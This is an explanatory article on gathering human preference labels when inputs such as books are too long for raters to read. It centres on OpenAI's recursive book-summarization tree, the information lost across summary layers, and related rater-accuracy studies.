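# Human feedback when the input is too long for any rater to read

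## Why a long input breaks ordinary preference labelling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A rater reads a request and two model-written responses, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train the model towards the kind of response that raters pick. This lets them teach qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as what makes a summary good.

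All of this assumes that the rater has read whatever the responses are about. That assumption is safe for a chat question or a forum post, but it fails when the request concerns a novel, a legal case file, hours of video or the long record of an AI agent's work. A book takes a rater about 12 hours to read, and Meta's Llama 3 team called human annotation of long inputs impractical.

### From one choice to a trained model

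In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used preference labelling on a task where it works well. Their models summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and raters chose between two summaries of the same post. The better summary was the one that more faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary.

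Those choices train a second model, the reward model, which takes an input and a response and returns a single number, the score r. For two responses A and B to the same input, the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical rule for paired comparisons, turns the scores into a prediction about the rater:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning if it leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. For each label, training reduces the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point, so the labels that the reward model predicts worst change it most. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score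 of the human-written reference summaries.

The policy is the model that developers want to improve. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

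In either version, the rater's choice is the only step in which a person looks at the input. The loss has no term for whether the rater read it, so a guess counts as much as a label from a rater who studied the whole text.

Raters disagree about short texts too. In the Reddit work, carefully trained raters matched the researchers' choices on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers matched one another on 73%. Perfect agreement is therefore the wrong target when raters compare summaries, however long the source. It is a fairer target for questions with one correct answer, which is partly why so many experiments on long inputs use such questions.

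Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. If each one concerned a different book that took 12 hours to read, the raters would need about 778,000 hours, or close to 390 years of full-time work. A rater who has finished a book can judge many pairs about it, which reduces the reading time per label, but the reward model then trains on far fewer books.

### What the rater cannot see

*L-Eval* (2023), a test suite for long-context models, reprints a question about a short story from an earlier dataset called QuALITY: why did Syme accept the mission with Tate? One response is that he needed a way back to Earth, and the other is that he felt he would collect a reward along the way. Both are short, fluent and believable, but the second is correct according to *L-Eval*.

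A rater who has not read the story has no reason to prefer either response, and studying the two sentences more closely will not provide one. A passage about Syme's motives would settle the choice if the rater also had some assurance that no later passage overturns it.

Summaries are even harder to judge. A rater can look up a claim that a summary makes, but cannot search for an omitted event they do not know about. Reading part of the input therefore helps somewhat in judging faithfulness (whether the input supports what a response says), but much less in judging completeness (whether the response includes the important and relevant things in the input).

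When the input is long but the subject is ordinary, a rater could judge well given enough hours, and can usually check a passage once somebody points to it. People often confuse this difficulty with two others. When the response is long, such as a forty-page report answering a one-line question, the rater has everything in view but must weigh hundreds of claims and reduce them to a single choice. When the rater doesn't understand the subject, as when a layperson compares two diagnoses, an extra hour will not help much, even if the text is only three lines long.

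In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used separate tasks to study two of these difficulties, lack of knowledge and lack of time. The first task used exam questions from a collection called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The second used QuALITY questions, which any fluent, college-educated reader of English should be able to answer after reading the story, but a five-minute limit kept participants from reading it in full. Working alone, people scored 57% on the exams and 49% on the stories. Although the scores are close, help that makes up for missing knowledge need not make up for missing time. Real documents tend to combine the two problems, since a case file, for example, is long and also takes legal knowledge to understand.

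### Where gold labels come from

To measure a shortcut's accuracy, researchers need gold labels, which they take as correct. Somebody has to produce those labels without using the shortcut.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used groups of readers with no time limit. The texts, mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg along with magazine articles and other nonfiction, average 5,159 tokens. Bowman and colleagues describe a typical story as about 5,000 words and put the reading time at 15 to 30 minutes. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four answer options. Three other people, or five for questions meant for testing models, then read the whole text and answered every question about it. The gold answer is the one that more than half of the group,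 including the writer, chose. They dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. The gold answer differed from the writer's on about 4% of the original questions.

Pang and colleagues then had three new readers answer each of 367 questions. The readers' majority vote matched the gold answer 93.5% of the time, which is good evidence that the questions have answers readers can find. The work cost $9.10 a question, for texts that a person can finish in half an hour.

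For whole books, researchers have paid people to read the entire text before judging summaries of it, which is affordable for a small test set but not for a training set. It costs less to recruit people who have already done the reading. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) did this in *LongBench v2* for documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. They recruited 97 students and graduates, who uploaded papers, textbooks, novels and other files they had read or used and wrote four-option questions about them, each with the answer and supporting evidence. A reviewer attempted each question, then looked at the answer and evidence and decided whether the answer was correct. In a final check, 68 of 70 sampled questions proved completely correct, from which Bai and colleagues estimate an error rate of around 3%. However, the final check relied on evidence supplied by the question's own writer, so it could have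 missed a contradicting passage 300 pages away.

In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) used a program to produce the gold answers before the text was written, so no one has to read the text to know them. The program lays out the facts of an invented criminal, medical or financial case and works out which conclusions depend on which evidence. A language model then writes this up as a case file of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. To check the gold answers, the team gave three people per question a packet with only the relevant entries, about four on average. The majority judgment matched the gold answer on 173 of 200 questions, and a closer look at the other 27 found no wrong gold answers. People were therefore wrong or failed to agree on more than one question in eight, which shows that the reasoning was not easy even with a short input.

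Gold labels for long material can also be wrong. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examines LVBench, a set of questions about long videos. Thirty-four annotators from an outside firm wrote their own answers, citing the stretch of video that supported each, before they saw the published key. The correct answer changed on 313 of 1,530 questions. In 219 of those cases the firm had reworded the option, which may mean anything from a clarification to a real correction. In the other 94, the correct answer moved to a different one of the original options. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 annotations in a set of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. The errors were mostly in questions that capable systems answer correctly, so the old key marked good answers as mistakes.

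### People against the clock

Most raters get less than half an hour per label, and Pang and colleagues measured how well people answer with less than a minute. Five people saw each QuALITY question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer. Most of the five answered incorrectly on 49.9% of the questions. Workers earned a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten questions, so by this rough estimate individuals got just over five in ten right, compared with two and a half from guessing.

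Five minutes does not seem to be enough either. The 49% that Bowman and colleagues report is for 100 QuALITY questions and leaves out one of their five participants, who scored 89% unaided. They reasonably excluded that person because the experiment needed people who could not do the task alone. Including all five gives a better measure of how well hurried readers do, and raises the average to 57%. Comparing that with the untimed 93.5% slightly overstates the difference, because the untimed figure is the majority vote of three people, which corrects some individual mistakes. The gap is still very large, even though the texts are only 5,000 words long.

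LongBench v2 has the best figures for longer documents. Its median document has 54,000 words, which would take about three to five hours to read at the speed Bowman and colleagues assume. Bai and colleagues chose 24 expert reviewers from the 97 recruits by major and year of study. The experts could search within the files, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know", which they did on 8% of questions. They answered 53.7% correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

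| Task | Questions | Median length (words) | Expert accuracy | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 175 | 51,000 | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions across several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 36% | 6.1 |
| Learning a skill from a long text | 81 | 71,000 | 63% | 8.3 |
| Long dialogue histories | 39 | 25,000 | 79% | 8.2 |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | 44% | 6.4 |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 33 | 49,000 | 73% | 6.4 |

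Length alone does not explain these numbers. Experts were 75% accurate at ordering the events of novels with a median length of 96,000 words, but only 22% accurate on questions that draw on several academic papers, with a median length of 27,000 words. They also did slightly better on documents above 128,000 words than on those below 32,000, though the mix of tasks differs between the two groups. A plausible explanation is that searching works when the question contains the words to search for, and fails when the answer depends on relating passages that share no obvious keyword.

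The 53.7% probably understates what people can do in 15 minutes. If an expert answered a question correctly within 3 minutes, Bai and colleagues sent it back for its writer to make harder, so the final set excludes the questions that experts found easiest. Pay may also have lowered the score. Experts earned a flat 25 yuan per review, subject to random checks, and the median times suggest that many stopped well before the limit. The human score of 100% on the "Easy" questions is uninformative because, according to the notes to the LongBench v2 leaderboard, that category contains only questions that the experts answered correctly within 10 minutes.

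These human results date from 2024, when the best model Bai and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 57.7%. Models have since widened their lead over people. In August 2026, SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gave scores of 61% to 65% for four open-weight models. The same month, a model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, listed 69.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 67.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 108 longest inputs, where the experts also scored 53.7%, *LongHarness* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answering directly and 76.9% for Qwen3.8-Flash using software that let it search the documents and keep a running file of evidence.

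A model now beats a hurried expert by 15 points or more, which makes it an obvious candidate for helping or replacing raters. But it still misses roughly a quarter to a third of the questions. Bai and colleagues never measured an expert who had taken the three to five hours, so we don't know how the model compares with one.

Workarounds either reduce what the rater has to read or replace the rater. Raters can judge summaries of short pieces, then summaries of those summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. They can read an excerpt instead of the full text, or check a response one claim at a time. A model can help them with a critique, a summary or a conversation about the text, or two models can debate in front of a judge who has not read it. A model that can process the entire text can also write the labels itself. Long video requires the same kinds of shortcut. Each method introduces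 its own errors, and a reward model trained on the labels learns whichever errors don't average out.

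## Collecting labels on a tree of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model to summarize whole novels, using labels from people who had not read the novels. They cut each book into short passages and had the model summarize each one. The model then summarized the summaries, repeating this until a single summary covered the book. Raters judged one step at a time, so they read at most a few pages for each judgment.

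Wu and colleagues describe their book summarizer as a version of two proposals from 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round. In principle, a person could handle a hundred-page design document this way while looking at only small parts of it. But the experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the person's place. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which simpler agents help the user judge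 the work of the agent being trained. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user would rely on agents that summarize the plot or report on how the characters develop, and those agents would also be trained with human feedback.

### From a book to a tree

A simple program divides the book into passages of about 600 tokens, a page or two of print, cutting at paragraph breaks where possible. Summarizing one of these passages is a leaf task, the lowest in the tree and the only kind whose input is the original text. The program then joins 10 to 13 consecutive leaf summaries into a new text for the model to summarize. That task has height 1, because one layer of summary separates its input from the book. Summaries from height 1 become the input at height 2, and so on up to the root, the task whose summary covers the whole book.

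The training books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. An average book gives a tree of roughly this shape:

| Height | Tasks | Input | Input length (tokens) | Summary limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | 200 | A passage of the book | about 600 | 128 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | up to 1,664 | 192 |
| 2 | 3 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | up to 1,536 | 384 |
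| 3 (root) | 1 | 3 summaries from height 2 | up to 1,152 | 384 |

Wu and colleagues report the number of tasks at heights 0 and 1, and the counts at greater heights follow from joining at most eight summaries at a time. About nine in ten tasks are leaves, at height 0. A rater judging the root summary reads three short summaries, totaling well under a thousand words, instead of the novel.

Shorter texts need fewer layers. OpenAI put some of its trees online, and Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*. The play's 25,433 words became 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, then one summary of 116 words.

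A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow without knowing who the characters are, so the model also receives the summaries that come just before it at the same level of the tree, as many as fit. For pages 5 and 6 of a book, it would see the full text of those pages and the last part of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the original text of the preceding pages, but this worked less well because their models, from the GPT-3 family, could handle only 2,048 tokens at once. That limit covered the earlier summaries, the new input and the model's answer.

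Every task in the tree has the same form, a text to summarize with optional background, so one model can do all of them. Wu and colleagues first trained separate models for heights 0 and 1, then found that a single model for all heights did better.

### What the rater judges

To collect a preference label, the program picks one task from the tree. If the task is above the leaves, the best existing model first writes the summaries that feed into it. (People could write these, but Wu and colleagues judged that far too expensive.) The policy then produces two summaries of the same input, and a rater reads the input and chooses the better summary. Raters also wrote their own summaries, called demonstrations, which the model learned to imitate before it was trained on comparisons.

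Training then works much as it did for Reddit posts, with one reward model scoring summaries at all heights of the tree. Each task is a separate episode, so the policy's reward for a summary depends only on that summary's score, not on how well the final summary of the book turns out. Training therefore never requires a judgment about a whole book, but it also doesn't reward the policy for keeping a small detail in chapter 2 that explains the ending.

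Raters had three main criteria. Coverage means being complete, with a penalty for including minor details. Accuracy means being faithful to the passage, and coherence means that someone who has not seen the passage can follow the summary. A fourth criterion, abstraction, favours describing larger arcs and themes over listing events. It matters mostly higher in the tree, and raters decided how much weight to give it. Smaller rules covered style. For example, a summary should follow on from the earlier ones, keep to the present tense, and mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]".

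A longer summary can hold more information, so raters who reward information will tend to pick the longer one, and the policy will learn to fill all the space it has. Wu and colleagues asked raters to judge how well each summary used its own length, so a 100-token summary could beat a 200-token one by making better use of its 100 tokens. They report that length had an insignificant effect on quality.

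The most consequential instruction told raters to compare each summary with the text it directly summarized. At a leaf that text is from the book, but at height 2 it is a set of summaries that a model wrote from other summaries. A height-2 summary that repeats a mistake from a lower summary therefore counts as accurate. Wu and colleagues considered having raters judge how well a summary covers the corresponding stretch of the book, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when needed. They found this more appealing because raters would then judge the root summary against the book itself. They chose the simpler rule because their models could not read that much text, and the alternative would have complicated the software and made the raters' work harder.

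Raters usually labelled the opening leaves of a book one after another, which saved time because they already knew the story so far. But this meant they had read pages that the model had only in summary. Wu and colleagues later listed this as one of their mistakes, because the raters and the model were no longer doing quite the same task.

### What a label costs

Timings for the leaves show where a rater's minutes go. Reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes, and choosing between two summaries took another 1.5. Since the reading is the larger part, raters typically received three summaries of the same passage and compared them in all three pairs, which spreads one reading over three labels:

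2.5 / 3 + 1.5 ≈ 2.3 minutes per label

The raters actually took 1.8 minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the three comparisons overlap. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has usually settled the choice between A and C, so the third label takes little time and adds little information. Over the whole tree, a set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes, or three to five minutes per label.

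Without the tree, a rater needed 12 hours or more to read a book and over an hour to write its summary. Wu and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time raters spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Someone who reads the whole book and then compares three summaries spends about four hours per preference label, roughly a hundred times the 2.3 minutes for a leaf label. That reader would need to judge about 860 pairs on the same book to bring the average down to 2.3 minutes.

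Using a tree of summaries saves time because raters label only a small sample of tasks from many books, relying on the model to generalize to the rest. Labelling every leaf of one book would be slower than reading it. Reading all 200 leaves at 2.5 minutes each takes more than eight hours, and collecting three comparisons on every leaf would take 23 hours, nearly twice as long as reading the book from cover to cover. A leaf label also carries less information than a label from someone who has finished the book. The reward model can learn from it that a summary left out the most important event on a page, but not whether that event matters to the novel.

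### Training from the bottom up

The input at height 2 is the model's own writing, so at the start of training a rater there would have been comparing summaries of gibberish. Wu and colleagues therefore began with the 10 to 13 leaves at the opening of each book, which they call the first leaves. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the height-1 task that joins them. Together, the leaves and that task form the first subtree, which covers the opening 5% to 7% of an average book. Labels came from the full tree only in the last phase. The team had no formal test for when to change phases and moved on when it considered the model "good enough". Further training at the leaves generally improved the ratings of height-1 summaries too, which supports starting at the bottom.

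Within each phase, the team repeatedly had raters compare outputs from the current best policy, trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, and used reinforcement learning to produce a new policy. Each new run started from the latest model trained by imitation, because reinforcement learning tended to narrow the model's style. At one point, the policy very often began its summaries with a character's name followed by "reflects".

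In the last phase, the program picked a level of the tree at random and then a task from that level, so each of the few tasks near the root was far more likely to come up than any one leaf. Only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning were leaves, compared with nine in ten when the model summarizes a book.

### Forty books from 2020

Raters had to read whole books to judge the finished model's summaries of them. Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to the book-review site Goodreads, all too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters read each book in full and each wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

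The two readers agreed on which model-written summary was better nearly 80% of the time, slightly more than the 73% to 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries of Reddit posts. So judging summaries of a 400-page novel is not inherently more subjective, provided the raters have read the novel.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. There were three summaries for each of 40 books, so 5% is only about six summaries. The model's average was far below the average for human-written summaries, which OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), puts at about 6. All six nonfiction books in the set were among the 11 with the highest ratings for model-written summaries, although the model had trained mainly on fiction.

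The largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did clearly better when trained with reinforcement learning on comparisons than when trained only to imitate demonstrations. The gain was smaller for models with 6 billion parameters.

More surprisingly, a model trained only on the first subtree, with no labels from beyond the opening pages or above height 1, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the full tree. The same pattern appeared on BookSum, an existing collection of book summaries, where the first-subtree model scored 43.2 and the full-tree model 41.5 on a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. The last 175-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they had already decided to report the earlier one.

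They could not explain this. They had done little tuning of the largest models because it required so much compute, and the heavy sampling of higher tasks may have hurt performance on the leaf tasks. They also could not rule out a bug or an unlucky run.

This is partly good news for anyone paying raters, since labels from the first few pages of many books appear to help a lot. But labels from higher up the tree brought no measurable improvement in this experiment, and the tree exists to make those labels possible. Raters need it to judge a summary of a whole plot, though not a summary of a single page.

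The results from the 40 books also don't show how accurate the labels were. The readers scored the finished summaries, whose quality depends on the policy, the reward model and the labels together. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a rater who had seen only the summaries below the root would choose the same summary from a pair of root summaries as a rater who had read the book. That test would have given an accuracy figure for the tree to compare with those for hurried readers on QuALITY and LongBench v2.

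### Choosing or writing

Wu and colleagues tested whether raters' time is better used writing demonstrations or comparing the model's attempts. They used a model with 6 billion parameters and, to save time, worked only with the first leaves. They trained three versions of the model by imitation, on a quarter, half and all of their demonstrations. They then gave the quarter and half versions one round of reinforcement learning each, with about as many comparisons as that version had seen demonstrations.

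| Labels | Result | Rater time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | Baseline | 1,083 |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | About equal to 10,000 demonstrations | 736 |
| 20,000 demonstrations | Little better than 10,000 | 2,167 |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations | 1,472 |

The hours are calculated from the leaf timings above, with 6.5 minutes for reading a passage and writing a summary. In both cases the mixture takes about a third less time than demonstrations alone, and at the larger size it also produces a better model.

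This is surprising because a comparison records only one choice between two options, while a written summary gives the model a hundred or more words to learn from. A plausible explanation is that the model soon learns what a typical human summary looks like, and further examples then repeat what it already does. Comparisons are between summaries the model itself wrote, so they concern the mistakes it still makes. Early in training those summaries are poor, and Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become more efficient only once the model has reached a certain quality.

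The finding should not depend much on the source being a book, since a leaf is just a short passage. It is unknown whether the finding holds near the root. Wu and colleagues also thought their leaves were too long. Their reward model did worse on 600-token passages than an earlier one did on Reddit posts, and they wrote that they would have learned sooner whether the method worked if the leaf task had been smaller.

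### Since 2021

GPT-3 needed a tree because it could read only a few pages at once, whereas current models can read an entire novel. Raters are no faster than they were, so there is still reason to give them smaller tasks. Yet no published work since then appears to have trained a model on human preference labels from a summary tree. An AI company may have done it privately, since these companies disclose little about how they collect labels.

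OpenAI soon turned to other kinds of help for raters. Its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) lists the book summarizer as its first example of a model that assists human evaluation, followed by a model that supports its answers with quotations and links from the web, and one that writes critical comments on its own output. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, wrote that as of early 2024 there was little safety research on splitting tasks directly, because breaking every problem into simple parts is very hard in practice.

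Summarization is unusually easy to split because a summary of summaries is still a summary. Answering questions about a book is harder to split. When Wu and colleagues tried to answer 100 questions from ordinary root summaries, they judged that 10 could be answered correctly. They then added the question to every task in the tree, asking the model to answer it or else summarize whatever was relevant, and the number rose to 29. But each question then needed its own tree, with about 200 leaves for an average book. Raters labeling such a tree would also have to judge whether a passage is relevant to a question, even though that may depend on something 200 pages later.

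Other researchers have used a tree of summaries without labelling it this way. *BooookScore* (2023) studies book summaries by models that are prompted, without special training, to merge summaries in layers. People marked confusing parts of the finished summaries, and the researchers used those marks to classify the errors.

The closest successor in training is *Video ReCap* (Islam, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a model that describes clips of about a second, then segments of about three minutes, then whole videos averaging 28 minutes. As in the book tree, each level uses the descriptions from the level below, and training starts at the bottom. The model also receives video features at every level, so it does not depend entirely on its own earlier text. People wrote descriptions for all three levels, including 8,267 summaries of whole videos, and a language model wrote more for the upper two.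 These are all demonstrations, with no comparisons between outputs from which to train a reward model.

Work with human raters and divided tasks continued in evaluation. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model split a judging task into subtasks and fill in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to a person. The items included factual questions and records of agents' actions, not books. The most common answer among three raters was correct on 64.5% of items with this help and 62.5% without it. But on items the model got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. In one of the eight datasets, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and different conditions may account for some of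 the change. The result is still a warning for summary trees, where a rater above the leaves sees only what a model has written.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still presents the general idea as something developers could try. In this approach, people check easier subtasks and their judgments carry up to the main task.

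## What is lost as summaries are built on summaries

Checking the individual steps of a summary tree is enough only if each summary contains the information required to write the one above it. In the book trees that Wu and colleagues built, summaries often omitted some of that information, so a rater who followed every instruction could still produce a label that was wrong about the book.

### A passage without its surroundings

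In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. When writing the lowest-level summary, the model had only a page or two of text and some earlier summaries, and it wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". A rater who has read only the same page could easily accept this mistake.

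Confusion between characters topped the raters' list of problems, and missing context probably explains much of it. In one model-written summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, a brother named Buzz dies of a heroin overdose, and then so does a basketball player named Nana. The human-written summary has one brother, Nana, and one death. It looks as if the lower summaries used two names for one person and the model that joined them could not detect this.

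The final summary also depends on where the program cuts the book. Wu and colleagues varied the cuts at random and got noticeably different book summaries, even from models set to write without randomness.

### Details too small to keep

A clue in a mystery novel looks unimportant until the solution, which may come 300 pages later. Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds through small details. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, but together they form one of the book's main themes.

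The raters' instructions make this worse. Their coverage criterion penalizes minor details, so a rater who compares two summaries of a page should pick the one that omits the clue. That label is correct for the page, but many labels like it teach the policy to leave clues out.

Developers of memory systems for AI assistants face the same difficulty. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that these systems compress a conversation before anyone knows what questions will be asked about it. Those questions often depend on details that seem minor at the time, such as exact values, dates, negations and rejected options. In a case file or the record of an agent's work, such details can determine which of two responses is right.

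Central facts can disappear too. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, perhaps because few single pages of the book need to state that he was president.

### Four summaries deep

The tree for an average book reaches height 3, so a fact must survive four summarizations to appear in the root summary. As an illustration, suppose each summarization keeps a given fact with the same probability, independently of the others:

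- at 0.9 per step, the fact reaches the root with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66
- at 0.8 per step, it reaches the root with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

If the ending makes sense only to someone who knows three such facts, all three survive with probability 0.28, even at the higher rate.

*RECON: Reasoning with Condensation* (2025), which is unrelated to the case-file benchmark of the same name described earlier, checked 100 summaries of search results and found that 86 kept the information needed to answer the question. The other 14 had lost details such as names, dates and numbers. At that rate, the needed information would survive four rounds of summarizing about 55% of the time. This is a rough guide at best for novels, which differ from search results. The search system could also recover a lost fact by searching again, which a rater with only the summaries cannot do.

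A constant rate of loss is a simplification. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, as a model repeatedly rewrites a summary of what it knows about the user. After session 8, the fact was 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30 its wording had hardly changed, but it had moved to 93% of the way through. The summary then outgrew its length limit, the software cut off the end, and by session 35 the fact was gone. In a book tree, an event that many passages mention has more chances to reach the root than a clue that appears once.

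The data processing inequality implies that a summary cannot hold more information about a question than the text it came from. *ConCise* (2026) concludes from this that early facts fade steadily as a model rewrites its own summaries, but the theorem also allows for no loss at all. *MaxIM* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, if each step loses at most ε of the relevant information, then t steps lose at most t × ε. The loss can even be zero if the summary has room for everything that matters, but a tree that reduces 100,000 words to 384 tokens does not have that room.

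The theorem also assumes that the summarizer uses no information except the text. Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in *Harry Potter*, and their model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort, a name they had removed. Tests on famous books can therefore make a tree look better than it is.

Mistakes accumulate along with omissions. On the seven-point scale, whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than summaries from any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors from every level ending up in the final summary. But raters of the whole-book summaries had read the book, while raters of the separate tasks compared each summary with its direct input. Some of the difference may therefore come from errors that were already present in the separate tasks but that only a reader of the book could see.

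### Right for the task, wrong for the book

Suppose the mistaken marriage proposal in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice* reaches height 1, so that it is part of the rater's input. One candidate summary repeats the proposal, and the other describes an invitation to dance. Because raters judge a summary only against its direct input, the correct label for the task is to prefer the summary with the proposal, even though it misdescribes the book.

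More careful raters would not help. Say that the input favours the truly better summary in a share q of pairs, and that raters correctly judge what the input favours in a share a of pairs. If the two kinds of error are independent, a label agrees with the book with probability

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With q at 0.8 and a at 0.95, that comes to 0.77. Perfect raters would raise it only to 0.80. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured q for a summary tree, but as long as the input is right more often than not, more careful rating cannot raise the result above q.

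It also limits what a developer can learn from agreement between raters. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another less when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent. Confusing inputs therefore produce noisy labels, but a developer can detect the noise from the disagreement. A clear input that contains a false statement is more dangerous, because raters will agree on the wrong choice.

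In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe an alternative they did not adopt, in which raters would judge each summary against the book and could open the original text whenever the lower summaries seemed contradictory or confusing. For example, in one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Mo dies in a crash and later turns up at a wedding. In the human-written summary, Finn dies instead, and Mo is her best friend. A rater with only the lower summaries might notice the contradiction, but would need to look up the crash in the book to resolve it.

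Wu and colleagues thought access to the text might have let fewer errors accumulate, and they found the idea especially attractive if the model could also answer the rater's questions. They left it for later, partly because GPT-3 could read so little at once.

### Inputs that change during training

The policy's input above the leaves of the tree is text that a model wrote. Each round of training changes how the model writes, so it also changes the inputs the policy receives the next time it summarizes a whole book. Researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift. The effect is strongest late in the book and high in the tree, where more of the input depends on earlier output. A label collected at height 2 compares two summaries of an older model's text, and the reward model has to apply what it learned from that label to summaries of a newer model's text.

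Wu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the disappointing results of training on the full tree, where the last large model was worse than the one before, but they did not measure how much harm it did. If they moved up the tree before the lower summaries were good enough, raters were comparing summaries of poor text, and the labels became noisier. Too much training on the higher tasks may also have contributed, and the best full-tree model had indeed lost some quality at lower heights while improving at higher ones. The last model, however, received lower ratings at every height, which makes a simple trade-off between levels a less likely explanation.

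They first guessed that the imitation-trained model or the reward model had deteriorated. Neither had become significantly worse on the lower tasks, so they suspected the reinforcement learning. Noisy labels are a plausible cause, but this one training run is weak evidence that they were responsible.

### Testing whether judgments decompose

All of this concerns one way of splitting one task. Ought, a research organisation, tested what it calls factored cognition, the broader idea that people can judge something complex by judging small pieces of it separately. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews, which are short enough that an expert can read them in full and supply gold labels.

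The expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

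Ought compared the claim alone (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with smaller claims that each had quotations (depth 2).

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would score about 51%. Judges working on pieces did better because they accepted nine or ten true claims and only one or two false ones, though they still rejected more than half of the true claims. The figures are also generous, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to keep false acceptances low. Three other settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether depth 2 was really better than depth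 1.

One error involved a false claim that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. The evidence against the claim was spread across the review, so no 200-character quotation could contain it. In another review, a paragraph describing scenes from the film was favourable as a whole, but no single sentence showed this, so short quotations gave judges little reason to accept a true claim. Both problems also occur in book trees, although these reviews were only about a page long.

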